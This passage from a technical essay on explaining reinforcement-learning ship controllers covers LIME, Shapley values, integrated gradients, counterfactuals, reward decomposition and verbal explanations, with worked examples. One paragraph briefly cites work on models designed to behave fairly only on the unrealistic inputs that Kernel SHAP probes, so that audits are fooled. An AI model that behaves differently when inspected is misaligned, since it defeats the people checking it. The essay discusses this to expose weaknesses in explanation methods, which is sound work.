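| 0.1 | 28.9 | 48.9 |
| 0.5 | 24.4 | 44.4 |
| Very large | 20 | 40 |

All four rows are correct, each for a different neighbourhood. An explanation that gives the slopes without the width is therefore incomplete.

*OptiLIME* (2020) found that a narrower neighbourhood lets the line fit the model more closely but makes the slopes less stable from run to run, since LIME draws new variations each time. At $\sigma = 0.01$, 5,000 evenly spread variations together weigh less than a single one at the centre, so the result depends on the few that happen to land nearby. This would hardly matter for the smooth formula above, but the docking network switches between linear formulas from region to region, so a different handful of points could give different slopes. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that uncertainty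 in an explanation can also cast doubt on the model. Developers can roughly estimate this uncertainty by running LIME several times on the same decision.

Most of LIME's running time is spent running the model on every variation. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed less than 3 seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a model of 1,000 decision trees with 5,000 variations, and around 10 minutes to explain a prediction by a large image network. They also note that a model may be far from linear even close to the decision, in which case no line describes it well. A LIME explanation can at least include a measure of how well the line fits the variations, which would serve the same purpose as the shaded gap between tree and network in the NTNU developer's display.

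### Shapley values: dividing up a difference

Shapley values come from 1950s game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. In a model, the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output and its output in a reference situation, called the baseline. If the baseline is a stationary ship at the harbour entrance, the difference to divide among the inputs is 70 − 10 = 60 kN.

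Most of the division is obvious, since the formula has a term of 10 for nearness and a term of 30 for speed. But the remaining 20 kN appear only when the ship is both close and fast. Shapley values deal with this by switching the inputs from their baseline values to their real values one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the results:

| Order | Added by nearness | Added by speed |
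|---|---|---|
| Nearness first | 20 − 10 = 10 | 70 − 20 = 50 |
| Speed first | 70 − 40 = 30 | 40 − 10 = 30 |
| Average | 20 | 40 |

So nearness gets 20 kN and speed gets 40 kN, which is each input's own term plus half of the shared one. With $M$ inputs, the value for input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $v(S)$ is the output when only the inputs in the set $S$ have their real values. The sum covers every set $S$ that leaves out $i$, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those inputs come before $i$.

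The difference is divided this way because only Shapley values satisfy all three conditions that Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) list in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. Two inputs that always add the same amount get the same value, and an input that never adds anything gets zero. When two models are added together, each input's value for the combined model is the sum of its values for the separate models.

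Even under these conditions, an input that affects the result can have a Shapley value of zero, which most people would take to mean that it has no effect. If the last term of the thrust formula were $-20du$, nearness would add 10 kN when it comes first and remove 10 kN when it comes second. Its Shapley value would then be zero, although moving the ship to the quay would change the thrust by 10 kN at either speed. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) demonstrates that exact Shapley values can assign no importance to relevant inputs and some importance to irrelevant ones. It concludes that these values should be expected to mislead decision-makers.

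Calculating the values for a neural network also raises a practical problem, because a network that takes nine numbers can't run on five. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which uses the model's average output as the baseline and averages over the inputs that are missing. Their approximation for any kind of model, Kernel SHAP, fills the gaps with values from recorded situations. It then finds all the Shapley values at once by fitting a linear formula, much as LIME does, but with the weights

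$$\pi(S) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}.$$

The weight is infinite when $S$ contains no inputs or all of them, which forces the formula to match both the baseline and the decision exactly. For the thrust controller, with the stationary ship as the baseline, the two values must therefore add up to 60 kN. Switching only nearness adds 10 kN and switching only speed adds 30 kN, which leaves 20 kN. The fit splits this equally between the two inputs, giving 20 kN for nearness and 40 kN for speed, as before.

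LIME's weights come from a rule of thumb and offer no such guarantee. If LIME fitted a line to the four corners of the thrust table with equal weights, it would get $5 + 20d + 40u$. The slopes match the Shapley values, but the line predicts 65 kN when the actual decision was 70 kN.

Kernel SHAP can take a lot of computation. Without the contact flag, the docking agent has eight inputs, which makes 256 combinations of known and missing inputs. If the program fills the gaps from 100 recorded situations, explaining a single moment takes 25,600 runs of the network, or about 4.2 billion multiplications. The tree with 312 leaves needs at most twelve comparisons and 40 multiplications. Each further input doubles the number of combinations, so for models with many inputs the program has to use a sample of them. Lundberg and Lee also describe a faster version for neural networks, Deep SHAP, which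 passes contributions backwards through the layers, but it treats the inputs as independent and the network's non-linear steps as if they were linear.

### Integrated gradients: adding up slopes along a path

Integrated gradients also divide up the difference from a baseline, but they do it by moving all the inputs together. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced the method. It follows a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the real situation $x$, and at each point along the way it records how steeply the output rises with each input:

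$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)\,dt.$$

For the thrust controller, $d = u = t$ along the line. The slope for nearness is $10 + 20t$, which averages 20, and the slope for speed is $30 + 20t$, which averages 40. The results again add up to 60, a property called completeness.

A program approximates the integral with a limited number of steps. With ten steps, using the slope at the end of each, it would get 21 and 41, a total of 62 instead of 60. With 100 steps the total is 60.2. The developer can therefore easily use completeness to check whether there are enough steps, but this shows only that the arithmetic is right, not that the explanation is good. For the docking agent, 100 steps and five commands would take 500 slope calculations, compared with 25,600 runs for Kernel SHAP, but the program needs access to the network's weights.

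Integrated gradients work well for outputs that level off, such as the command for a docking thruster close to its limit, where LIME with a narrow neighbourhood would find almost no slope. If the output is $\tanh(3d)$, where $d$ is nearness, the slope at $d = 1$ is about 0.03, although nearness has raised the output from 0 to 0.995. Integrated gradients assign the full 0.995 to nearness because they add up the slopes along the line from $d = 0$ to $d = 1$, including the steep part.

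Shapley values and integrated gradients agree here, but they don't always. If the combined term were $20d^2u$, the four corners of the table would stay the same, and so would the Shapley values. Integrated gradients would give 23.3 for nearness and 36.7 for speed, because the new term is steeper in $d$ than in $u$ along the line.

The straight line is also a choice. A path that first brings the ship to the quay and then speeds it up gives nearness 10 and speed 50, the same as the first row of the Shapley table, and the total is still 60. According to *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), which looks for a better path than the straight line, every path keeps the method's main mathematical properties except possibly symmetry. Earlier claims that only integrated gradients has these properties turned out to have counterexamples. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023),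 in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give stricter sets of conditions that only integrated gradients meets. Someone who accepts those conditions has a reason to use the straight line, but the line may still pass through situations no ship could be in.

For the investigator, the difference between LIME and the other two methods matters more. Shapley values and integrated gradients divide among the inputs the 60 kN by which the thrust exceeded the baseline. LIME's 30 and 50 measure how sensitive the thrust was to a small change in each input at that moment, so their sum of 80 doesn't correspond to any actual amount of thrust. If the investigator read the Shapley value of 40 as a sensitivity, they would expect a ship slower by a tenth of full speed to get 4 kN less thrust, when it would get 5 kN less.

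### Choosing the baseline

So far, the baseline has been a stationary ship at the harbour entrance. Other baselines give quite different Shapley values for the same 70 kN:

| Baseline | Thrust there | Nearness | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary at the entrance | 10 kN | 20 | 40 |
| Halfway in at half speed | 35 kN | 12.5 | 22.5 |
| Stationary at the quay | 20 kN | 0 | 50 |
| Full speed at the entrance | 40 kN | 30 | 0 |

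Integrated gradients give the same numbers in all four cases. The methods aren't arbitrary, because the baseline serves as the foil in Miller's account of "why" questions. Speed alone explains why the thrust was higher than for a ship lying at the quay, and nearness alone explains why it was higher than when the ship came in at full speed. The investigator can misread the numbers if software sets the baseline and the display doesn't show it.

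Image researchers often use a black picture as the baseline because a classifier's score for it is close to zero. A docking controller has no equivalent neutral input, because setting all its inputs to zero would describe a ship at the berth, on the right heading and touching an obstacle. A program can instead use many recorded situations as baselines and average the results. The attributions then add up to the difference between the output and the average output for those situations, as *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) sets out for integrated gradients.

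Comparing with an average can even reverse the sign of an attribution. In the invented leaf of the docking tree with the formula $0.8x - 30u + 5$, distance $x$ had a positive importance at 20 m and 0.4 m/s, and speed $u$ had a negative one. For a linear formula with independent inputs, Lundberg and Lee show that the SHAP value is simply

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \text{average of } x_i).$$

If the averages are 30 m and 0.5 m/s, distance gets $0.8 \times (20 - 30) = -8$ kN and speed gets $-30 \times (0.4 - 0.5) = +3$ kN. Distance now counts toward less thrust because the ship is closer than usual. Unlike the tree's importances, these values would stay the same if the distance were measured from another point, but they now depend on which dockings went into the average.

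### Inputs that move together

When Kernel SHAP fills in a missing input, it ignores the values of the inputs it has kept. This would be fine if the inputs were independent, but in a fixed harbour with a single berth, the docking ship's position and heading completely determine the distance and direction to the nearest obstacle. If Kernel SHAP keeps the position from one moment and takes the obstacle distance from another, it runs the network on a combination of inputs that can't occur in that harbour.

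Kumar and colleagues describe the same problem for a model whose third input is the product of the first two. Almost every combination that the program tries breaks this rule, so it is unlike anything in the training data. The model's output for these combinations may be close to arbitrary, but the program still uses it to calculate the explanation.

In normal dockings, ships slow down as they approach, so the thrust controller never encounters full speed at the quay. Explaining its output in an ordinary situation can still depend on that case. Suppose someone wants to explain why a ship lying still at the quay gets 20 kN of reverse thrust, and compares it with a ship entering the harbour at full speed, which gets 40 kN. The Shapley values are +20 kN for nearness and −40 kN for speed, but calculating them requires the controller's output for full speed at the quay, which is 70 kN.

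A second controller might give the same commands in every situation that occurs, but order no thrust if the ship were at the quay at full speed. Its values would be −15 for nearness and −5 for speed. The two controllers would dock the ship in the same way, yet nearness to the quay raises the thrust according to the first explanation and lowers it according to the second.

Integrated gradients avoid the problem in this example because the midpoint of the straight line between the two situations is a ship halfway in at half speed, much like in a real docking. But a straight line between two positions on opposite sides of a pier would go through the pier, while the obstacle distance along that line might never fall to zero. LIME also varies the inputs independently, although a narrow neighbourhood limits how unrealistic the combinations can get.

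Anyone who wants to hide something can exploit this weakness. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and colleagues (2020), who designed models that discriminated against people in realistic cases but behaved differently on the unrealistic combinations of inputs that Kernel SHAP tests, so the explanations made the models look fair.

### Repairs and what they cost

*The Kernel SHAP Method* warns that the original Kernel SHAP can give a completely wrong answer when the inputs depend strongly on one another. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2021) adapted the method to fill in missing inputs only with values that fit the known ones.

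Using only realistic combinations requires information about which input values occur together. Kumar and colleagues point out that an exact calculation needs a separate probability distribution for each set of known inputs. The docking agent's eight inputs form 256 such sets. Developers have to estimate these distributions from recorded dockings, and any errors in the estimates carry over into the explanation.

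The repaired values also mean something different, because an input can get a nonzero value even if the controller never uses it. Suppose the records contain only two situations, equally often: a ship at the entrance at full speed, where the controller's output is 40 kN, and a ship lying still at the quay, where it is 20 kN. The average is 30 kN. For the ship at the quay, nearness and speed can each be inferred from the other, so either one alone explains the whole drop of 10 kN, and each gets −5 kN. Both values would stay the same if the controller never used nearness.

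Whether that is a fault depends on what the user wants to learn. Someone checking for hidden discrimination may want to know that a model could infer a person's race from other data, but a developer who wants to know which sensor the controller relies on would be misled. Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22, because the original method relies on situations that never occur and the repaired one may credit inputs that the model ignores.

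Repaired values also depend on how many related inputs there are. If the developers added a third input that changed together with nearness and speed, each of the three would get −3.3, so speed would seem less important even though the ship behaved as before. The docking agent's inputs include several such overlaps.

Another fix, which Kumar and colleagues attribute to Frye and colleagues (2019), uses knowledge of cause and effect. It averages only over the orders in which causes come before their effects. A ship's position determines its distance from the nearest obstacle, so position would come first and get the credit for any information the two share. The method can work with partial knowledge, but its results depend on how much the developers know and whether they are right.

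*Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* (Hickling, Zenati and colleagues, 2022) describes two studies by Remman and colleagues of the controller for a robot arm that moves a lever. In the first, ordinary SHAP gave the arm's joints less importance than the researchers had expected, perhaps because the inputs were correlated. In the second, they used a partial causal order to include indirect effects and considered the explanations better. They thought these explanations would help researchers and data scientists but weren't well suited to non-experts.

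### Heat maps for camera images

All these methods work best when each input means something by itself. A single pixel of a camera image doesn't, and an image may have millions of them. LIME therefore divides an image into patches and repeatedly greys out some of them. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies photographs as "retro" because of their sepia tone. LIME misses this reason because no single patch is responsible for the classification.

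Grad-CAM produces a heat map of the regions that most increased an output. It works on convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image and record where each one finds its pattern. Each record is a coarse grid called a feature map. As *Grad-CAM* (2016) explains, the method uses the slopes flowing into the last convolutional layer. It first averages the slope of the output $y$ over all the cells of each map $A^k$, which shows how much that pattern matters, and then adds up the maps with these weights:

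$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big),$$

where $Z$ is the number of cells in a map. Finally, it enlarges the result $L$ to the size of the image.

Suppose the reverse thrust came from a camera network with two feature maps, one for quay edges with a weight of 0.6 and one for open water with a weight of −0.2. A cell where the quay map reads 5 and the water map reads 1 gets $3 - 0.2 = 2.8$ and is highlighted. A cell with only water gets a negative total, which is set to zero. The calculation takes one run forwards through the network and one backwards, so it needs much less computation than Kernel SHAP.

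Grad-CAM's heatmap is blurred because the last convolutional layer usually has few cells. In an image 1,120 pixels wide, each cell of a 14-by-14 grid would be 80 pixels wide, enough to hide a mooring line or a small boat. Grad-CAM may also highlight only one of several similar objects, and it leaves out anything that lowered the output, such as the open water in the example.

For a docking ship, a heat map could show that the network responded to the quay, but not whether it ordered 70 kN because the quay was near or because the ship was approaching fast, since speed has no location in the image. Hickling and colleagues report that He and colleagues (2021) calculated SHAP values for both a drone's own motion and the feature maps of its camera network, so the two can be compared. The researchers tested the explanations in simulation and on a real drone.

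### Attributions for the docking agent

In *Explainable AI methods on a deep reinforcement learning agent for automatic docking*, Løver, Gjærum and Lekkas compared Kernel SHAP, LIME and linear model trees on a docking agent. According to Hickling and colleagues, the trees were best for real-time explanations because the other two methods needed too much computation. For explanations after the event, SHAP was better than LIME, although it might be susceptible to biased predictions. An earlier NTNU thesis on path following made a similar comparison and found that SHAP helped to analyse the controller's behaviour but, unlike a tree, didn't give an overall view of the policy.

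Hickling and colleagues give no running times, and the result probably depends on the settings. A modern processor can run a network of this size 25,600 times in well under a second if the software groups the runs into large batches, but running them one after another takes much longer. Halving the number of recorded situations also halves the work. Speed is therefore a weaker argument for the trees than it was in 2021. The trees still have the disadvantage of describing a copy of the network, whereas Kernel SHAP and LIME query the network itself.

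Gjærum and colleagues also object to SHAP and LIME because the inputs of robotic systems are seldom independent. Calculating importance with a tree avoids unrealistic situations, because it only multiplies the current inputs by their weights. Overlapping inputs are still a problem, though, because the tree and the network may rely on different ones.

The attributions from the first tree also show that a correct calculation can be hard to follow. In one docking, the ship's position and heading relative to the berth seemed to matter most for about the first 250 steps. From then until the ship reached the berth at about step 750, the importances changed rapidly as the ship's situation moved from one leaf of the tree to another. An officer watching the numbers during this period, which was most of the approach, could have learned very little from them.

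A later master's thesis, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for the docking of a marine vessel* (2023), applied SHAP and LIME to docking agents with nine inputs and five commands. It obtained attributions for each input and command but did not establish how to use them in practice. It recommends looking into counterfactual explanations, which would show a captain what changes to the situation would have made the ship act differently.

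## Explaining what would have changed a decision, and what an action was for

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change in the situation that would have led to a different decision. For the docking ship, it shows an investigator how much slower the ship would have had to be for the controller to order less reverse thrust. Shapley values attribute 40 kN of the thrust ordered to the ship's speed, but they don't provide this information.

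### Searching for the nearest different outcome

The invented thrust controller follows the formula $f = 10 + 10d + 30u + 20du$, where $d$ is the ship's nearness to the quay and $u$ is its speed. When the ship arrives at the quay at full speed, both are 1 and the thrust is 70 kN. Suppose the investigator asks what would have reduced the thrust to 60 kN. If only the speed changes, the thrust is $20 + 50u$, which equals 60 when $u$ is 0.8, meaning the ship is a fifth slower. If only the nearness changes, the thrust is $40 + 30d$, which equals 60 when $d$ is about 0.67, meaning the ship is two-thirds of the way in from the harbour entrance.

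Nobody can solve a neural network on paper like this, so a program has to search. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed looking for the input $x'$ that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\; \lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2 + D(x,x').$$

Here $x$ is the real situation, $y'$ is the output the user asks about and $D$ measures the distance between two situations. The first term penalises outputs far from $y'$, and the second penalises inputs far from $x$. The program raises $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to $y'$. The search can use the same optimisation software as training, but it adjusts the input and keeps the weights fixed. It can get stuck at a change that is better than similar changes but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues therefore start it from several random points, and the different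 end points can serve as alternative explanations.

### Which change is smallest

The result depends on how $D$ measures distance. These are the nearest situations with a thrust of 60 kN under three measures:

| Distance measure | Nearness $d$ | Speed $u$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the changes | 1 | 0.8 |
| Sum of the squared changes | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Sum of the changes, each divided by the input's usual variation | 0.67 | 1 |

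Squaring favours several small changes over one large one, which makes the explanation longer. The last row measures each change relative to the input's usual variation, assumed here to be 0.3 for nearness and 0.1 for speed. A speed change of 0.2 is then twice the usual variation, while a nearness change of 0.33 is only 1.1 times. Wachter and colleagues suggest this measure as a first choice and define usual variation as the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of an input's recorded values from their median.

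They used a network that predicts law students' first-year grades to show why scaling matters. For a student with an above-average prediction, they asked what would have made it average. When they measured the changes as unscaled squares, the answer was to lower the previous grade average from 3.7 to −1.6, which is impossible, and barely change the entrance exam score. With the measure they recommend, the exam score fell from 48 to 32.4 and the grade average stayed the same.

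Which answer is more useful depends on who is asking, though, and a distance measure can't capture that. The answer about speed is more useful to an officer, because the ship has to approach the quay but could have braked earlier and arrived more slowly. The answer about nearness is more useful to an investigator who suspects a faulty distance sensor, because it shows how large an error would have reduced the thrust to 60 kN. The search also assumes that one input can change without affecting the others, which is true of a sensor error but rarely of the ship's real movements. An investigator who already knows the correct reading can skip the search and rerun the controller with that reading.

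Many other counterfactuals are also true, because every situation on a curve between the two single changes gives exactly 60 kN. A counterfactual that mentions only speed is therefore not evidence that nearness didn't matter. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals, which also makes it harder to mislead them. If only one were required after a collision, a manufacturer could truthfully report just the one that draws attention to the crew's speed.

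### Counterfactuals for the docking agent

A bank approves or refuses a loan, so it is clear when its decision has changed. The docking agent's commands vary continuously, and a force of 40.1 kN instead of 40 kN is different without being interesting. Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022), in *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs*, therefore look for a small change to a few inputs that produces a large change in the commands. Their program uses the 312-leaf tree that imitates the network:

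1. Find the leaf for the current situation and rank the other leaves by how close they are to it in the tree.
2. In each of the closest leaves, use the linear formulas to find the situation with the best balance between a small change in the inputs and a large change in the commands.
3. Give that situation to the network and report the commands it returns.

Because the tree only suggests a situation and the network computes the commands for it in the last step, the counterfactual is true even where the tree is inaccurate. The tree's importances, by contrast, describe the tree and may not hold for the network it copies. An inaccurate tree can still make the counterfactual less useful, by suggesting a situation in which the network's commands hardly change or by missing one closer to the original situation in which they do.

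A user can also ask why the agent gave one command instead of another. The search then looks for a nearby situation in which the command is as close as possible to the one the user named. (The printed formula for this case has a sign the wrong way round and would push the command away from it.)

Across 250 situations, the program took an average of 0.036 seconds to produce an explanation. Each explanation is a table of changes to eight inputs and five commands, which an officer would need much longer to read. Gjærum and colleagues did not test whether these explanations help anyone understand the agent.

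They also argue that explanations for robots need to be physically possible but not actionable, since it makes no sense to ask a robot to change its state. This goes too far for a ship with a crew, because the crew can act on an explanation by slowing down earlier next time. But the researchers did find that impossible explanations were a problem in one test, of a network that balances a pendulum. The network's inputs included the two coordinates of the pendulum's free end. That end always lies on a circle, and changing one coordinate alone almost always moves it off. Preferring counterfactuals that changed few inputs therefore produced pendulums that could not exist. When the researchers replaced the coordinates with the pendulum's angle, every counterfactual was possible.

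They expect this repair to be much harder for the docking agent, whose obstacle inputs depend on its position in the harbour. In the simulated harbour, a program could recalculate these inputs for each counterfactual position before giving the situation to the network. In a real harbour, the program would also need the positions of other boats.

### Dividing the expected reward

Some questions have no counterfactual answer of this kind. A captain who asks "Why turn to starboard and not slow down?" is comparing two actions in the same situation, so the answer has to compare what each action leads to. Many reinforcement learning methods estimate this as $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. But if the totals are 250 for turning and 220 for slowing down, the captain can see only that the agent rates turning higher, not why.

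Reward decomposition divides the total into the parts of the reward that the developers wrote:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a).$$

The docking agent's reward has four parts, which might give the following estimates (the numbers are invented):

| Reward for | Turn to starboard | Slow down | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being near the berth | 150 | 145 | +5 |
| Heading | 90 | 115 | −25 |
| Avoiding obstacles | −10 | −70 | +60 |
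| Closing in on the berth | 20 | 30 | −10 |
| Total | 250 | 220 | +30 |

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues suggest showing only the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. The disadvantages of turning add up to 35, and the advantage for obstacles alone is 60, so the short answer to the captain is that turning keeps the ship clearer of obstacles. The display could add that the main disadvantage is a worse heading.

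The parts are misleading if a program learns each one separately. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested an older method of this kind on a simple grid with gold and treasure. One step below the treasure, the agent kept walking into a wall. It estimated the gold reward as if it would go for the gold next, and the treasure reward as if it would go for the treasure next. Staying put therefore appeared to lead to both rewards, whereas taking the treasure ended the game. A docking agent trained this way might likewise count both the safety of staying in open water and the reward for reaching the berth. Juozapaitis and colleagues avoid the problem by calculating every part for the action with the highest total. They proved that the parts then converge to the correct values in problems small enough to list every situation in a table.

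They also applied decomposition to a simulated lunar landing. Near the landing pad, the choice to fire the main engine depended almost entirely on extra rewards for low speed and a short distance to the pad, and hardly at all on the penalty for crashing. Developers add such rewards to guide learning, as Rørvik did with her reward for closing in on the berth. The lander consistently landed safely, but its developers would want to know that these rewards had largely replaced the actual goal.

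The docking network outputs only commands, so its developers would also have to train the separate estimates. Actor-critic methods already train two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) divided the critic's estimate in one such method and found that the agent performed about as well as before.

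Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested whether such estimates help people with no training in AI. They asked 124 participants to predict an agent's moves in a simple strategy game and then describe how it worked. Each participant saw bars for each part of the expected reward, maps of the inputs that most affected the estimates, both, or neither. Those who saw both described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither. Eight people noticed that the agent expected penalties for attacking its own side even when it attacked an enemy, and all eight had seen the reward bars.

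However, in 3 of the 14 decisions, the participants with both explanations were the worst at predicting the agent's move and those with neither were the best. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Participants had at least eight minutes for each decision, far longer than an officer on a ship's bridge would have.

### Comparing one course of action with another

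A program can also answer a contrastive question by simulating both options and reporting how the outcomes differ. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) does this by adding a bonus to the action the user asked about. The bonus fades as the simulated situations move away from the present one, so the agent follows the user's suggestion for a while and then returns to its own policy. The program translates the results into terms people can follow, such as falling into a trap or reaching the goal.

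The docking agent's developers could use their simulator in the same way, slowing the ship for 20 seconds and then letting the agent continue. They might find that the ship still docks but passes 3 m from a moored boat instead of 15 m. This would answer the captain's question more directly than a difference of 60 points, but only for a harbour without wind, because the simulation doesn't include wind.

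In a survey of 82 people, van der Waa and colleagues found that most preferred explanations of the agent's strategy to explanations of a single action. The agent had to cross a small grid, where the best next step was usually obvious, so the preference may not hold for harder tasks. Contrastive explanations are also not always easier to understand. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) reports a user study that compared complete descriptions of a policy with descriptions of how it differed from a known one. The complete descriptions were generally more effective when they were no longer than the contrastive ones, and no worse when they were longer.

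*Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant test for ships. It explains the choices of a conventional collision-avoidance planner, which scores each possible manoeuvre by adding up seven penalties, including those for collision risk, breaches of the collision rules and deviation from the planned course and speed. The display compares the proposed manoeuvre with the original route and with an alternative, such as a port turn or a lower speed. For each comparison, it shows the penalty that the proposal reduces most, in terms a navigator knows, such as the closest distance to another ship. The system simulates how the traffic will move, so it can show this explanation before the manoeuvre begins.

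The planner chooses by these costs, so every reason in the explanation is one it used. But the explanation mentions only a cost on which the proposal is better, so an officer doesn't learn where the proposal is worse. In the study, four experienced officers judged the proposals. The results suggest that the comparisons helped them understand the planner's objectives and were most valuable when several ships were involved, but could also increase their workload. Jose and colleagues therefore suggest giving explanations on demand or only in certain situations.

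### A collision-avoidance network with a divided critic

Yoshioka and Hashimoto (2024), in *Explainable AI for Ship Collision Avoidance*, applied similar ideas to a neural network that steers around other ships. They trained it with an actor-critic method and divided the critic by task:

$$Q = Q_{wp}(s_{wp}, a) + \sum_i Q_{ca}(s_i, a).$$

The first part estimates the value of a rudder angle $a$ for reaching the next waypoint, using only information about the waypoint. The second gives a separate value for each other ship $i$, based only on that ship's position and movement. A low value marks the ship as dangerous.

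In simulation, the controlled ship met up to six others. Most started on courses that would bring them close to it within 10 to 30 minutes, although each run lasted only 20 minutes. The controller could turn the rudder by up to 5 degrees but could not change speed, so the answer to "Why not slow down?" would always have been that it couldn't. The reward had no term for the collision rules. No ship entered the safety zone around the controlled ship in Yoshioka and Hashimoto's example runs, but they give no success rate over many runs.

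They use the critic to infer what each turn was for, by comparing its value with that of sailing straight on:

$$p = Q(s,a) - Q(s,0).$$

In one run, the ship turned right after 600 seconds, which raised the value for avoiding collisions. At 750 seconds it turned left, which raised the value for reaching the waypoint and lowered the value for avoiding collisions. Yoshioka and Hashimoto interpret the left turn as a return to the route that slightly increased the risk.

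An attention mechanism added to the actor shows which ship the controller was responding to. It gives every other ship a weight. These weights can be misleading because they always add up to 1, so a harmless ship may still get nearly all the attention once the danger has passed. The method therefore multiplies each ship's attention by its value from the critic, and the result is called "intention". A harmless ship with an attention of 0.9 and a value of −0.1 has an intention of only −0.09, while a dangerous ship with an attention of 0.5 and a value of −8 has an intention of −4. The display colours each ship's track by its intention.

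The display has two weaknesses as an explanation of the steering. First, the actor steers and the critic only rates its actions, so the critic's values need not match what led the actor to turn. Second, the parts may not mean what their names suggest. The waypoint part has no information about other ships, so it can't predict the reward the ship will lose by going around one. The critic is trained only to get the total right, so the collision part probably includes that lost reward. The display could therefore make another ship look dangerous partly because it blocks the route to the waypoint.

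Yoshioka and Hashimoto compared their two measures of intention over the same run. Both measures rose at around 600 seconds but followed different trends between 200 and 500 seconds, and the study does not show which was right. Yoshioka and Hashimoto conclude that seafarers can understand the system, but no navigator had judged its output. They leave expert evaluation to future work.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) studied agents that play Atari games in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* and found that the conclusions people draw from maps of an agent's important inputs are often subjective and impossible to test. They recommend using such maps to explore an agent's behaviour, not to explain it. The ship controller would be easy to test because it accepts any number of other ships as input. Developers could remove the ship with the strongest intention and see whether the rudder command changes.

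### When the consequences are due

An estimate of total future reward also doesn't show when the reward will come or how certain it is. In the docking example, the difference of 60 for obstacles could mean that a collision, which has a penalty of 600, becomes 10 percentage points less likely. It could just as well mean that the ship spends many fewer steps slightly too close to the quay without touching it. An officer would intervene to reduce the risk of a collision, but perhaps not to keep the ship slightly farther from the quay.

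*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) explains an action by the sequence of outcomes expected after it instead of a single total. *Explaining An Agent's Future Beliefs Through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* describes a related method that estimates when the agent expects a reward, how large it will be and how confident the agent is of getting it. Existing Atari agents could be retrained to provide these estimates with little effect on their performance. For a docking ship, such a method could distinguish a likely contact in the next 20 seconds from a possible one several minutes away, which would leave the officer time to watch and decide.

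## Explanations in words

Explanations of the docking agent have mostly been numbers, tables and drawings. An officer on the bridge would find a sentence easier to understand, such as "I'm slowing down because there is a boat to starboard." A program can fill in that sentence from the controller's decision logic or from a readable copy of it. A language model can write it after seeing what the controller did, or can make the decision itself and then give its reasons. All three methods could produce the same sentence, but how far anyone should believe the stated reason depends on how the sentence is connected to the calculation that slowed the ship.

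### Sentences built from the decision logic

An explanation in words is most closely tied to the decision when the decision logic already consists of statements. In *Logic Programming for Developing an Interactive Explainable Naval Decision Support System*, El-Mihoub, Tholen and colleagues describe a program that advises a ship's crew on the collision rules. It is written in Prolog, a language whose programs consist of facts and rules. The program derives facts from ship-tracking signals, for instance that another vessel is ahead on the opposite course, and concludes from them that the two ships are meeting head-on. It explains its advice by listing the facts it used in near-English, much as MYCIN did with its rules.

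Someone still has to write the wording, though. The program also briefly summarizes each type of encounter with a sentence prepared in advance. According to this sentence in the published code for a crossing, a vessel approaching from another's starboard side must give way. The collision rules require the other vessel to give way, and one of the sample outputs gets this right. With an error like this, the program could give correct advice but explain it wrongly. Jose and colleagues also use prepared sentences, which their software fills in with details such as the closest distance to another ship or the number of a collision rule.

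A neural network contains no statements that a program could translate into words, so the program needs a readable substitute for the network. In *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2023) built such a substitute for unmanned surface and underwater vehicles that run software from the company SeeByte. That software is deterministic, not a neural network, but the researchers wanted a method that didn't require a deep understanding of the system it explains.

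They first interviewed an expert from the company and drew the expert's account of the vehicle's decisions as a tree. It leads to six behaviours: waiting, travelling, surveying, holding position, travelling on a changed route and avoiding an obstacle. It also told them which five things to record, including the current objective, the type of progress and whether the vehicle had found an obstacle. The rest of the method works as follows:

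1. Record these five states and the vehicle's behaviour during ten simulated missions, which gave 5,056 records.
2. Train a decision tree on the records to predict the behaviour from the states.
3. Use Shapley values to calculate how much each state contributed to a prediction.
4. Store the vessel, behaviour, cause and time, and let a rule-based program turn them into a grammatical sentence.

The sentences explain why the vehicle did something, why it had to change its plan, and what it would do if its state were different.

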